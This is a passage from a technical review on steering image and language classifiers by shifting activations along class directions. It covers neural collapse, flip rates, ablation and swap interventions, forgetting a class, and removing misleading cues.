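where z_k and z_t are the logits before the step. A class whose logit rises more slowly than the target's sets a minimum step, and the largest of these minimums decides when the target takes over. A class whose logit rises faster than the target's can block the change altogether. If C were 3 + 2.5α, B would never catch up with it.

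Logits change linearly along a straight line in activation space, so each class has the highest logit over at most one continuous interval. The region where a class is predicted is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced a method that uses this geometry to find the smallest change that alters a prediction. For a linear classifier with many classes, the method moves to the nearest face of the current region, whichever class is on the other side. The easiest label change is therefore often not the one an experimenter wants, and counting every changed label as a success gives a higher figure than the flip rate, which counts only changes to the target class.

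### Why mean differences can line up with the head's weights

In an idealised limit that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse, the mean difference is also the shortest route to the boundary, and no third class lies in between. Besides the shrinking clouds and the nearest-mean rule, neural collapse has two geometric properties. First, the class means, measured from the average over all classes, μ_G, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(C − 1), so three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Second, each weight vector w_c becomes proportional to its centred class mean, μ_c − μ_G, a property called self-duality.

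Self-duality makes w_t − w_s proportional to μ_t − μ_s. Because the class means are evenly spaced, every other class mean is equally close to the source and target means, so the logits of the other classes stay constant along the path between them. With ten classes, and logits scaled so that each class scores 1 at its own mean, the source and target logits are both 0.44 at the midpoint, while the other eight stay at −0.11.

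In *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, Kim and Do (2025) moved one class's activations towards another's in a fine-tuned vision transformer. Predictions switched at the midpoint with "no detours to other classes". They trained a few encoder layers to produce the shifted activations, rather than adding a vector on each run. Neural collapse predicts a clean switch, but less symmetric arrangements of class activations can also produce one.

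Papyan and colleagues' explanation of self-duality starts from a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe. For fixed activations and squared-error loss, the best head weights are

W = (1/C) MᵀΣ_T⁺,

where the columns of M are the centred class means, Σ_T is the covariance of all activations together, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which extends matrix inversion to matrices without an inverse. This is a close relative of Fisher's discriminant. Σ_T is the sum of the within-class covariance and the between-class covariance, MMᵀ/C. Once the within-class part is zero, the formula reduces to W = M⁺, and for evenly spaced means M⁺ is a multiple of Mᵀ. Each weight vector is then a multiple of its class mean. Papyan and colleagues also proved a version for cross-entropy loss, using a result that gradient descent on fixed, separable activations tends towards the classifier with the widest margin.

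This argument applies once the clouds have shrunk to points. If they are small but not yet points, their size affects the discriminant's angle from the mean difference only when large weights are penalized. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the angle in the two-cloud example is 36.0 degrees for the original clouds and 4.2 degrees when their covariance is divided by 100, because the penalty then outweighs the scatter. Networks are often trained with a similar penalty, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

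Experiments also suggest that weight decay contributes to collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small image networks about 3,900 times with six optimisers, and found that collapse appeared within realistic training times only with weight decay. It also depended on how the optimiser applied the decay. Adam adds it to the gradient, while AdamW shrinks the weights directly. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, the mismatch between head weights and class means fell by 80% during training with Adam but only 45% with AdamW, although both runs reached almost zero training error.

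*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that when classes are of equal size, the best solutions for these networks are approximately collapsed, and more tightly so with depth. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds these solutions. When classes are of unequal size, minimizing the usual loss, averaged over all images, need not align the class means and classifier weights. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the loss within each class first restores the alignment at the minimum.

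Alignment can also fail when the head and encoder are trained separately. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) examined encoders trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, and then fitted a linear head. Each class's activations clustered tightly, but their average squared distance from the class's weight vector was about 1, where perfect alignment would give 0.

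Collapse is weaker on the data that most intervention experiments use. Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding flipped or cropped copies of the training images. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found only moderate collapse in a large residual network trained on ImageNet, and none when the training images included mirrored copies. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the spread within ImageNet classes averaged about 33% of the length of the class mean, and attributes this partly to augmentation and early stopping. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found no reliable collapse on images outside the training set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that convolutional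 networks trained from scratch were closer to collapse than fine-tuned vision transformers.

Neural collapse is therefore a good reason to expect some alignment at the last layer, but it doesn't guarantee it in a given network. An experimenter can check by computing the cosine between μ_t − μ_s and w_t − w_s. The critical step along the mean difference is 1/cosine times as long as the shortest possible step. In the two-cloud example the cosine is 0.78, so the step is 1.28 times as long.

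### Steps at earlier layers

Before the last layer, the Jacobian, J_h, takes the place of the head's weights. It is a matrix that contains the rate at which each logit changes with each activation value. For a small step,

g(h + αv) ≈ g(h) + αJ_h v,

and the margin changes by about α times the target entry of J_h v minus the source entry. At the last layer J_h is simply W, and the formula is exact. At earlier layers it depends on h, so the same direction can raise the margin for one husky photograph and lower it for another.

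For larger steps, the rates themselves change along the way. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A step can switch such units on or off. Suppose that the margin along v is

m(α) = −3 + 2α − 4·max(0, α − 1).

At α = 0 the margin rises by 2 per unit of α, so the first-order estimate puts the critical step at 1.5. But at α = 1 a hidden unit switches on and the margin falls from −1, so the label never changes. The estimate can also miss a change that does occur. If m(α) = −1 + 3·max(0, α − 1), the initial slope is zero, so the estimate predicts no effect, but the target overtakes the source at α ≈ 1.33.

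Very large steps cause another problem in networks with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from an activation and rescales the result to a fixed spread. As α grows, the direction of h + αv approaches that of v, so the normalised activation approaches the same value for every photograph and the predicted label comes to depend on v alone. A very high flip rate at a huge step size may therefore mean only that the photograph no longer affects the label.

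One way to handle nonlinearity is to take several short steps. *DeepFool* changes pixels this way, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes. It approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current point, steps to the approximate boundary, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The same procedure works on activations, but it recomputes the direction at every step. For a fixed class direction, it is simpler to run the head at many values of α and record where the label changes.

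### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The Jacobian also helps to explain why a direction that separates two classes well can have little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the first-order effect into three factors. They studied how a step changes the total probability that a language model gives to words expressing a concept, but the algebra is the same for a classifier's target class. Let p be the current class probabilities, and let r be 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. Then the change in the target's probability, per unit of α, is approximately

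σ_p(J_h v) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, J_h v),

where σ_p and Corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation across classes, weighted by p.

- **Capacity**, σ_p(J_h v), measures how strongly the step changes the logits relative to one another.
- **Responsiveness**, σ_p(r), measures how easily the target's probability can move. It equals √(p_t(1 − p_t)), which is 0.5 when p_t is 0.5 but only 0.03 when p_t is 0.001.
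- **Alignment**, Corr_p(r, J_h v), measures whether the step favours the target over the other classes. A negative value means that the step suppresses the target.

For the husky photograph in the miniature classifier, the direction (1, −1) has a capacity of 1.54, a responsiveness of 0.44 and an alignment of almost 1. Their product is 0.68, so a step of 0.1 should raise the probability of malamute by about 0.068, and the actual rise is 0.073. For a step of 0.5, the estimate is 0.34 and the actual rise is 0.41, so the approximation is less accurate for the larger step.

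Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on four language models and 50 concepts by adding difference-of-means directions to activations on 16,000 passages of web text. For each factor, they compared cases in the top and bottom quarters. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Some such pattern had to appear because the effect of a tiny step is mathematically equal to the product of the factors. The experiment also showed that the factors still matter for steps of practical size, and that cases with exactly one low factor are common, making up 26% to 31% of those compared.

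Shafran and Geva's measurements of capacity partly explain why a direction can detect a class well but do little to change the prediction. The model's output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, around 1% of the dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than the weights of linear probes. When Shafran and Geva forced probes to stay within the sensitive directions, steering improved by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe uses to detect a concept therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the output.

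Shafran and Geva computed the locally best direction for the same concept in different passages, and in most models the cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.2. A direction from one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. At a classifier's last layer, by contrast, the best direction for raising a given margin is the same for every photograph. The 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for image classifiers, whose layers and outputs differ, but the result is a reason to test a class direction at an earlier layer on many photographs.

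Responsiveness matters less for labels than for probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the formula for the critical step doesn't include p. A target with a tiny probability is hard to reach because its logit is far below the largest logit, but a long enough step in a good direction can still make it the largest.

### Adding, removing, swapping and gating

Adding a vector is only one way to intervene along a direction. All directions in the table below have length 1. The third column applies to the last layer because u stands for w_t − w_s.

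| Intervention | New activation | Change in margin | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | α(u·v) | Is more of v enough to change the label? |
| Directional ablation | h − (h·v)v | −(h·v)(u·v) | Does the label depend on the component along v that the activation already has? |
| Swap | h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B | (h·v_A)(u·(v_B − v_A)) | Does the label become B if the component along A points along B instead? |
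| Gated addition | h + αv if h resembles class A, otherwise h | α(u·v) or 0 | Can a step change class A's labels without affecting other classes? |

Adding a direction and ablating it can lead to different conclusions about whether it affects the label. If two directions each carry enough evidence for "husky", removing one leaves the label unchanged, but adding more of either might change the label of another photograph to "husky". An unchanged label after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the direction does not contribute to the prediction.

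Ablation also depends on where zero lies. In the two-cloud example, the source mean is at zero, so setting the first number of the target activations to zero moves their mean onto the source mean, and the head labels 89% of them as source. If we added 5 to the first number of every activation and adjusted the biases to match, the classifier's predictions would stay the same, but ablation would move the target activations 5 units past the source mean. To avoid this, we can choose a reference point r and remove only the difference from r along v, which gives h − ((h − r)·v)v.

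Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a one-sided form of ablation in vision transformers. They want to counter attacks in which misleading text in an image changes the prediction, so they estimate a direction for the effect of the text and subtract

α·max(0, c)v, with c = (h·v)/‖v‖²,

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The maximum leaves activations with a negative component alone. Full ablation would raise that component to zero, pushing those activations towards the very effect that the method is supposed to remove.

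Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) introduced the swap in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They applied it to every image token in models that answer questions about pictures, and one model then described a red rose as blue. The activation's component along v_A sets the size of the step, so there is no α to tune, and a photograph with a weak component gets a small change. The swap removes this component completely only if v_A and v_B are perpendicular. Otherwise the new activation keeps a component of (h·v_A)(v_A·v_B) along v_A. Savietto and colleagues treat a successful swap as a sign that the vectors correspond to directions the model uses. It does show that the change affects the answer, but showing that the model relies on those directions takes further evidence.

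Kim and Do edit classifiers with gated addition, adding a vector to an activation only if the cosine between that activation and the mean of class A exceeds a threshold γ. The vector differs slightly from a difference of means. For each class, they subtract the mean activation in the pretrained network from the mean in the fine-tuned network, and then subtract the source's result from the target's. This equals the fine-tuned mean difference minus the pretrained mean difference, so a full step from the source mean lands exactly on the target mean only if the two classes had the same mean before fine-tuning.

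The gate acts as a second classifier and makes its own errors. It leaves a husky photograph's label unchanged if the photograph scores below γ, however good the direction is, and it applies the husky shift to photographs of other breeds that score above γ.

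## How often do predictions flip in trained classifiers?

At the last layer, the critical step gives the exact distance to a label change for any one activation. How often a class direction changes labels across a trained network must be measured by experiment. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the networks and classes differ and partly because researchers count changes differently. They may count images or pairs of classes, and they may report the result for one fixed step or the best result from several.

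### From gradients to finite steps

An influential early method measured the effect of a direction without moving anything along it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. A user collects example images of a concept such as "striped" and computes its concept activation vector v, scaled to length 1, by training a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random images. For each image of a class k, TCAV takes the directional derivative of the class's logit,

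S = ∇z_k(h)·v,

which is the rate at which the logit starts to rise as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. Since even a meaningless set of images yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, the concept "red" supported the prediction "fire engine", and stripes supported "zebra".

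A TCAV score of 1 doesn't imply that any label would flip. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, and *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that even a large S shows only that the gradient aligns with v, not how much v contributed to the decision. The score also measures sensitivity for a single logit, whereas the label depends on differences between logits. In the miniature classifier, a step along (1, 1) raises the husky logit by 1.5 per unit and the malamute logit by 2. Every husky photograph therefore has positive sensitivity to this direction, even though a long enough step changes the label from "husky" to "malamute". At the last layer, the gradient is w_k for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

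Later methods took finite steps. RCAV, from 2020, moves activations a set distance along a concept vector and records whether the class's probability rises. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) edits a text's representation because changing one attribute in its wording may not give a plausible text. The paper compares the classifier's predictions on edited representations with those on texts reworded to make the same change.

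### Keeping only what separates two labels

Instead of adding a class direction, one can remove everything else. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, did this at the last layer of text classifiers. For a predicted label a and an alternative b, they take the difference of head weights, u = w_a − w_b, and replace the activation by its projection onto u:

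C(h) = ((u·h) / (u·u)) u.

Any component perpendicular to u contributes equally to the logits of a and b, so projecting onto u leaves the margin between them unchanged, but it does change the other logits. For the husky photograph at (1, 2), with u = (−2, 1.5) for husky over malamute, the projection is (−0.32, 0.24). The husky logit is now 0.36 and the malamute logit is −0.64, so the margin is still exactly 1. The basketball logit, however, rises from −1 to 0.32, just below the husky logit.

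The projection therefore can't swap the two labels by itself. Jacovi and colleagues combine it with a second intervention, which removes a feature of the text. They then measure how much p_a / (p_a + p_b) falls, where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two labels. They tested the method on a classifier that labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or being neutral. In one version of the training data, every entailed sentence began with "Indeed," and every other sentence with "Though,". The method should pick out the planted word when the contrast involves the marked label, and some other word when it doesn't. It did so in 96% to 98% of cases, depending on which label was marked.

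They then studied a classifier that predicts one of 27 professions from a short biography. After they erased all linearly readable information about gender from the activations, paralegal's share against attorney fell by 0.804 on average. The share can fall by at most 0.5 if paralegal stays ahead, and by at most 1 otherwise, so attorney must have overtaken paralegal in at least 60% of the biographies. Masking only the names and pronouns in the text lowered the share by about 0.105. The erasure may have had a larger effect because biographies reveal gender in other ways, but it may also have removed some evidence about profession, which is strongly correlated with gender in this dataset (9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men).

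### The shifting test

Herdt and Otero Baguer tested thousands of class pairs to measure how often moving a representation along a class direction makes the target the top class. Their test has four steps.

1. For each class, they take up to 60 images that the network assigns to it and record the activation vector of every grid cell at a hidden layer, 40 layers into ResNet-50 and 27 layers into the smaller ResNet-34.
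2. An attribution method estimates how much each cell contributed to the class's logit. They discard cells with a negative contribution or with less than a quarter of the largest contribution in the image.
3. They train a linear classifier to separate the remaining vectors of the two classes. The normal of its decision boundary is the class direction.
4. Starting from images of the source class, they move the activations along this normal by ten fixed offsets, the same for all classes and networks, and keep the offset that gives the target class the highest confidence.

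The direction is a decoding direction, though perhaps not a pure one, because the linear classifier is trained for only 100 gradient steps. Stopping early, like penalizing large weights, moves a probe's direction towards the difference of means.

The experiments on the three ImageNet networks paired each of the 1,000 classes with ten random targets and repeated this five times. The fourth network segments tumours in stained tissue samples, and the experiment on it covered all pairs of its 37 classes. A pair counts as a success if the target becomes the top class and its confidence, averaged over the images, reaches a threshold.

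| Network | Target's mean confidence before the shift | After the shift | Success at 0.1 confidence | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.000 | 0.335 | 34.3% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.000 | 0.263 | 29.1% | 27.4% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.001 | 0.637 | 79.5% | 73.9% | 60.4% |
| Tumour segmentation model | 0.018 | 0.458 | 69.4% | 65.2% | 49.0% |

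These figures are shares of class pairs, not of images. An individual image may keep its old label in a pair that succeeded or flip in one that failed. Most pairs that passed the lowest threshold also passed the highest (86% in the ordinary ResNet-50).

Herdt and Otero Baguer kept the best of ten offsets for each pair and chose it on the same images that they scored, which raises the success rates. In an extreme case, if each offset worked for 4% of pairs independently of the others, the best of ten would work for about a third of pairs, because 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34. Neighbouring offsets on one line tend to give similar results, so the real inflation is probably much smaller. The 34.3% is best read as the share of pairs for which at least one of the ten steps worked. Selecting the offset on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would give an estimate of how well a chosen step works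 on new images.

Herdt and Otero Baguer didn't test random directions, but counting gives an upper limit on how often they would succeed. The model predicts only one class at each offset, so ten offsets can reach at most ten of the 999 possible targets. A direction chosen without regard to the target would therefore reach a randomly chosen target at most 1% of the time. The ImageNet results are far above this, so the directions carry information about their targets. For the tumour model, which has 36 possible targets, the same limit is 28%, so a measured baseline would be more useful.

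### Why does the robust network flip more?

Predictions flipped for more than twice as many pairs in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as in the ordinary one. Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's predictions the same under small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. It need not protect against the shift, which is applied after the first 40 layers and is not necessarily small.

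Herdt and Otero Baguer do not explain the difference between the networks. The later layers of the robust network may respond more smoothly, so that a long straight step keeps raising the target's logit instead of switching on units that cancel the gain. Alternatively, the difference may come from scale. The offsets are the same for every network, but activations may be larger or more spread out in one network than in another, so an offset that is about right for one could be too short for the other. Expressing each offset as a fraction of the distance between the two class means would help distinguish these explanations.

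The robust network was easier to redirect than the ordinary ResNet-50 with a shift in activation space, but harder to redirect with a constructed image. In the constructed-image test, Herdt and Otero Baguer extracted six typical concepts for a class, found a matching crop for each among images that the network assigned to other classes, and stitched the crops into a single image. With concepts from the layer used in the shifting test, the ordinary network predicted the intended class for 30.0% of classes and the robust one for 14.0%.

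### Which concepts favour one class over the other?

A class direction can combine many features, and a flip doesn't reveal which of them moved the margin. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the margin among separate concept directions. They approximate the activations of a class in a ResNet-50 as non-negative combinations of ten concept vectors c_1 to c_10, with amounts a_1 to a_10 for a given image. The importance of concept i for target t over alternative s is

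a_i × the average slope of the margin with respect to a_i,

where the average runs along a straight path from zero concepts to the amounts found in the image. If the head after the chosen layer is linear, the slope is constant and the importance is a_i (w_t − w_s)·c_i. A positive value means that the concept favours the target, and a negative value that it favours the alternative.

Comparing beagles with English foxhounds shows why the sign matters. A standard importance score considers the beagle class alone and ranks concepts by how much they affect the prediction "beagle". One of these concepts strongly favoured foxhound when the two breeds were compared. Another was important for beagle but made little difference between the two breeds. Several concepts raised both logits by large amounts, which mostly cancelled in the margin. More of the same concepts clearly favoured beagle over the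 Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

To test the scores, Visser and colleagues deleted concepts by directional ablation. Over 202 ImageNet class pairs, deleting the two top-ranked concepts moved the margin in the predicted direction by more than deleting two random ones. The advantage over the standard importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the alternative class. The test measured changes in the margin rather than flips, so a deletion that cuts a margin from 5 to 2 counts as a strong effect even though it does not change the label. They also advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because ten concepts only approximate the activations.

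### Scenes, medical images and language models

Doumanoglou and colleagues edited a ResNet-18 scene classifier's internal representation of a photograph that it had labelled "driveway" with 69% confidence. They changed only selected patches at the last convolutional layer, first removing one concept and then adding another.

| Edit | Label and confidence after removal | Label and confidence after addition |
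|---|---|---|
| Replace the road with a building | Driveway, 30.5% | Apartment building, 22% |
| Replace the building with an airplane | Driveway, 70.4% | Runway, 57% |

Neither removal changed the label, although removing the road more than halved the confidence in "driveway". Both additions produced a sensible new label. The confidence of 22% is low, but it was higher than the confidence in any of the other 364 classes. One photograph can't provide a flip rate, but it illustrates that adding evidence for a new class can succeed where removing evidence for the old one fails.

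In medical imaging, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a search for the smallest edit that flips a prediction. The network predicts a set of concepts from the image, then computes the label from them. The search uses the gradient of the target's logit to choose which concept values to overwrite, and stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of concepts. The result shows how few changes are enough to flip the prediction for one image. It can't be compared with the flip rate of a fixed direction, because the search adapts to each image and tries several edits.

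Language models also act as classifiers when prompted to choose a label. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) took expressions that models had correctly identified as literal or metaphorical and used differences of means to steer them towards the opposite label. Flip rates ranged from 8% to 75%. The highest was in Llama-3.1-8B, where 21 of 28 literal noun expressions became "metaphor", while steering metaphors towards "literal" flipped 14 of 27. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, only 2 of 25 literal noun expressions flipped. On a second task, interpreting metaphors, rates were between 4% and 19%. The samples are small, and one rate of 71% is based on five of seven expressions.

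*Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) asked two language models whether neutral objects, such as a piano, belonged with a concept, and then added a class-mean direction at the final block. This changed 11 or 12 of the 12 answers from no to yes for "desert", "ocean" and "Bob", but none for "prompt injection". A direction built without sorting the examples by their yes or no label flipped at most two answers, so the successful directions depended on the labels.

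The lowest rates come from *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which tested language models on geometric constraints, with 200 examples per task. At the largest step size, shifting representations along the difference of class means changed between 0% and 7.0% of predictions to the target class on one task, and none on the other. Random directions matched to the class directions changed 0.5% to 8.2% on the first task, so the small effect can't be attributed to the class direction. Larger steps could change many predictions, but not reliably to the intended class.

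### Layer, architecture and similarity of classes

Most of the available comparisons favour late layers. When Herdt and Otero Baguer repeated the stitched-crop test with concepts from the last convolutional layer, the share of classes for which it succeeded rose from 30.0% to 71.0% in the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 14.0% to 42.9% in the robust one. However, the last-layer crops were 74 pixels wide instead of 32, so they contained more of each object, which may explain part of the gain. They ran the shifting test at only one layer per network.

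*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) compares steering different numbers of layers in a vision transformer, but reports accuracy rather than flips. When the researchers steered the summary token at the last layer alone, accuracy was 68.1% on a 100-class dataset. It fell to 65.7% when they steered the last two layers, and to 59.4% with the last three, which was lower than with no steering. They suggest that the errors from each edit accumulate as later layers process them.

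The layer also affects where on the image grid an edit must go. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) made pairs of images with and without a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. They copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it, only at the cue's location, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the logit disappeared. In both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, this stopped working at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. By then, the cue's influence had spread to other locations. An edit confined to the cells that show the dog may therefore work at an early layer but fail at a later one, where the experimenter would have to edit the whole grid.

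Architecture seems to matter less than training among the networks in the shifting test. The flip rates of ResNet-50 and ResNet-34 differ by about five percentage points, while those of the ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 differ by 45. The tumour model's high rate is hard to attribute to any one cause because its task and images are different and it has far fewer competing classes. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested only convolutional networks. Kim and Do found a clean switch at the midpoint in a vision transformer, but they used a different procedure, so the two results don't show which architecture flips more easily.

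Similar classes should need shorter steps because their means are closer together, but the prediction can change to another similar class instead of the target. Herdt and Otero Baguer stitched together six crops meant to typify the Alaskan malamute, and the network classified the result as "Eskimo dog" with a confidence of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for husky and 0.14 for malamute. Crops chosen to contrast malamutes with huskies raised the malamute confidence to 0.50. Their shifting test doesn't show how similarity affects the success rate, because they drew the ImageNet targets at random and didn't sort the results by similarity.

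The tumour model was tested on one pair of skin tumours that look very similar, trichoblastoma and basal cell carcinoma. Shifting trichoblastoma images towards carcinoma raised the highest carcinoma confidence in an image from an average of 0.013 to 0.721. The reverse shift brought the highest trichoblastoma confidence to an average of 0.673. Masking the pixels that most favoured the original class worked only from trichoblastoma to carcinoma. In the other direction, it lowered the confidence in both classes.

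The features that separate two similar classes are often only a small part of the evidence for either. Jacovi and colleagues kept only the component that separates attorneys from a second profession and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved across all 27 professions. The divergence was 0.53 with disc jockeys as the second profession but 2.20 with paralegals, because the projection discarded the legal evidence that attorneys and paralegals share. Working with images, Visser and colleagues found that deleting the two concepts that most affected the margin between beagle and foxhound also changed the score of dogs as a group against all other classes. The effect tended to become more specific to the pair as they replaced the foxhound with less and less similar classes, and the same trend appeared across the 12 target classes they tested.

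## Can these directions correct or edit a classifier?

Moving or removing a direction can make a classifier stop predicting a class or rely less on a misleading background, without retraining the whole network. The other classes lose almost no accuracy in the best published cases, but in the worst, the edit breaks far more predictions than it fixes. An edit therefore has to be tested on the images it should leave unchanged as well as on those it is meant to affect.

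### Making a classifier forget a class

Kim and Do build their edits from Class Vectors. The Class Vector of class c, κ_c, is the shift in the class's mean activation during fine-tuning (further training on a new task), measured just before the head. They add κ_B − κ_A to move class A towards class B, and a negative multiple of κ_A to make the network forget class A.

To make the classifier forget class c, they add −1.5κ_c. Starting from the class's fine-tuned mean, −κ_c leads back to its pretrained mean, and the other −0.5κ_c goes past it. The extra distance matters in the idealised geometry of neural collapse. If ten classes all shared one mean before fine-tuning, and logits are scaled so that each class scores 1 at its own mean, adding −κ_c brings all ten logits to 0, a tie. Adding −1.5κ_c gives the forgotten class a logit of −0.5 and the other nine 0.06 each. The same step applied to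 the mean of another class raises that class's own logit from 1 to 1.17, so its predicted label stays the same.

The simpler version of the edit changes activations and needs no training. A gate compares each image's activation with the fine-tuned mean of class c, and adds −1.5κ_c only if the cosine between the two exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default). The other version changes the weights. Kim and Do take the average activation of one or more reference images of class c, add the editing vector, and train a small part of the encoder to map images of class c to that point. For forgetting, they trained only the last normalisation layer, which has about 1,500 parameters. The training loss covers only images of class c, so it does not penalise damage to the other classes.

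They tested both versions on a vision transformer, making it forget each of five classes in turn. Each cell gives the average accuracy (%) on the forgotten class, then on the other classes.

| Dataset | Before the edit | Class Vector, activations edited | Class Vector, weights edited | Random vector, weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.9 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 96.2 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
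| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.9 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 80.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.6 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 98.6 | 0.0 / 93.4 | 99.6 / 98.2 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 99.3 / 96.8 | 28.2 / 94.6 | 10.0 / 90.7 | 100 / 79.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 73.5 / 82.3 | 13.5 / 78.1 | 15.2 / 72.9 | 72.0 / 51.1 |

On the first three datasets, both versions removed the class completely. The results on RESISC45 and DTD were weaker and varied widely between classes. Kim and Do acknowledge that their method assumes well-separated classes and may fail when the images within a class differ a lot.

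The random vectors had the same length as the editing vectors, but Kim and Do applied them only through the weights. On MNIST, the fair comparison is therefore with the weight edit, which kept the other classes at 96.2%, rather than with the activation edit, which kept them at 99.7%. Kim and Do also used weight edits to interpolate between two classes, and predictions switched at the midpoint.

Random vectors are a weak baseline because, in a space of several hundred dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the head's weight vectors and barely moves the logits. Outperforming one shows that the Class Vector isn't arbitrary, but not that it works better than an ordinary difference of means or the forgotten class's own weight vector. The random edits still lowered accuracy on the other classes in four of the five datasets, which suggests that training the weights does some damage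 regardless of the direction. In a similar transformer that divides images into larger patches, the Class Vector weight edit cut accuracy on the other RESISC45 classes from 96.1% to 65.4%.

The activation edit can also damage other classes. In a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST, it left accuracy at 11.5% on the forgotten class and lowered it to 84.2% on the others, compared with 0.0% and 99.1% for the weight edit. The gate may cause this because a ResNet's final activations are never negative, so images of different classes can have high cosine similarity and pass the same threshold.

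Simply lowering a class's bias in the head until its logit is never the largest also reduces accuracy on that class to zero. This can't reduce accuracy on the other classes, because the only predictions it changes there were already wrong. The forgetting results therefore show that the Class Vector can suppress a label with little side effect, but not that the network has lost the information it learned about the class. After an activation edit, the encoder still computes everything it did before, and subtracting the editing vector restores the old prediction. This matters if the goal of forgetting is privacy, one of the motives Kim and Do give.

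### Removing a misleading cue

Most repairs instead aim to keep every class but stop the classifier from using the wrong evidence. Skin-cancer classifiers, for example, have treated a visible plaster as evidence against melanoma because plasters appeared only next to benign lesions in the training photographs. Researchers call such shortcuts Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

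In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) proposed two repairs. Both use a direction given by the weights of a linear classifier that separates activations with the artefact from activations without it. The first repair adds the artefact to the activations of other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts the class. The second leaves the network's weights unchanged and sets each activation's component along the direction to its average over clean images. The second repair assumes that the network encodes everything else in perpendicular directions, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

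*No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) applies steering methods from language models to this problem. It computes a direction from two groups within one class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training photographs show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Subtracting the mean activation of landbirds on water from that of landbirds on land gives a vector for the background, since both groups contain the same kind of bird. Subtracting the mean activation of one class from that of the other would give a vector that mixes bird and background.

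They compute this vector at each layer of a transformer from the token that feeds the head, and use it in one of two ways. In the first, they pick the single vector that works best on validation images and ablate it at every layer and token. In the second, they ablate a different vector at each layer and position. Both methods change only activations.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cue, such as landbirds on water. The ranges below cover vectors computed from different classes.

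| Dataset | Before | One chosen vector | A vector for each layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (cue: background) | 62.5% | 75.9–76.5% | 78.2–84.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour; cue: gender) | 47.8% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| UTKFace (gender; cue: age) | 74.3% | 76.5–79.7% | 47.1–51.0% | 81.6% |

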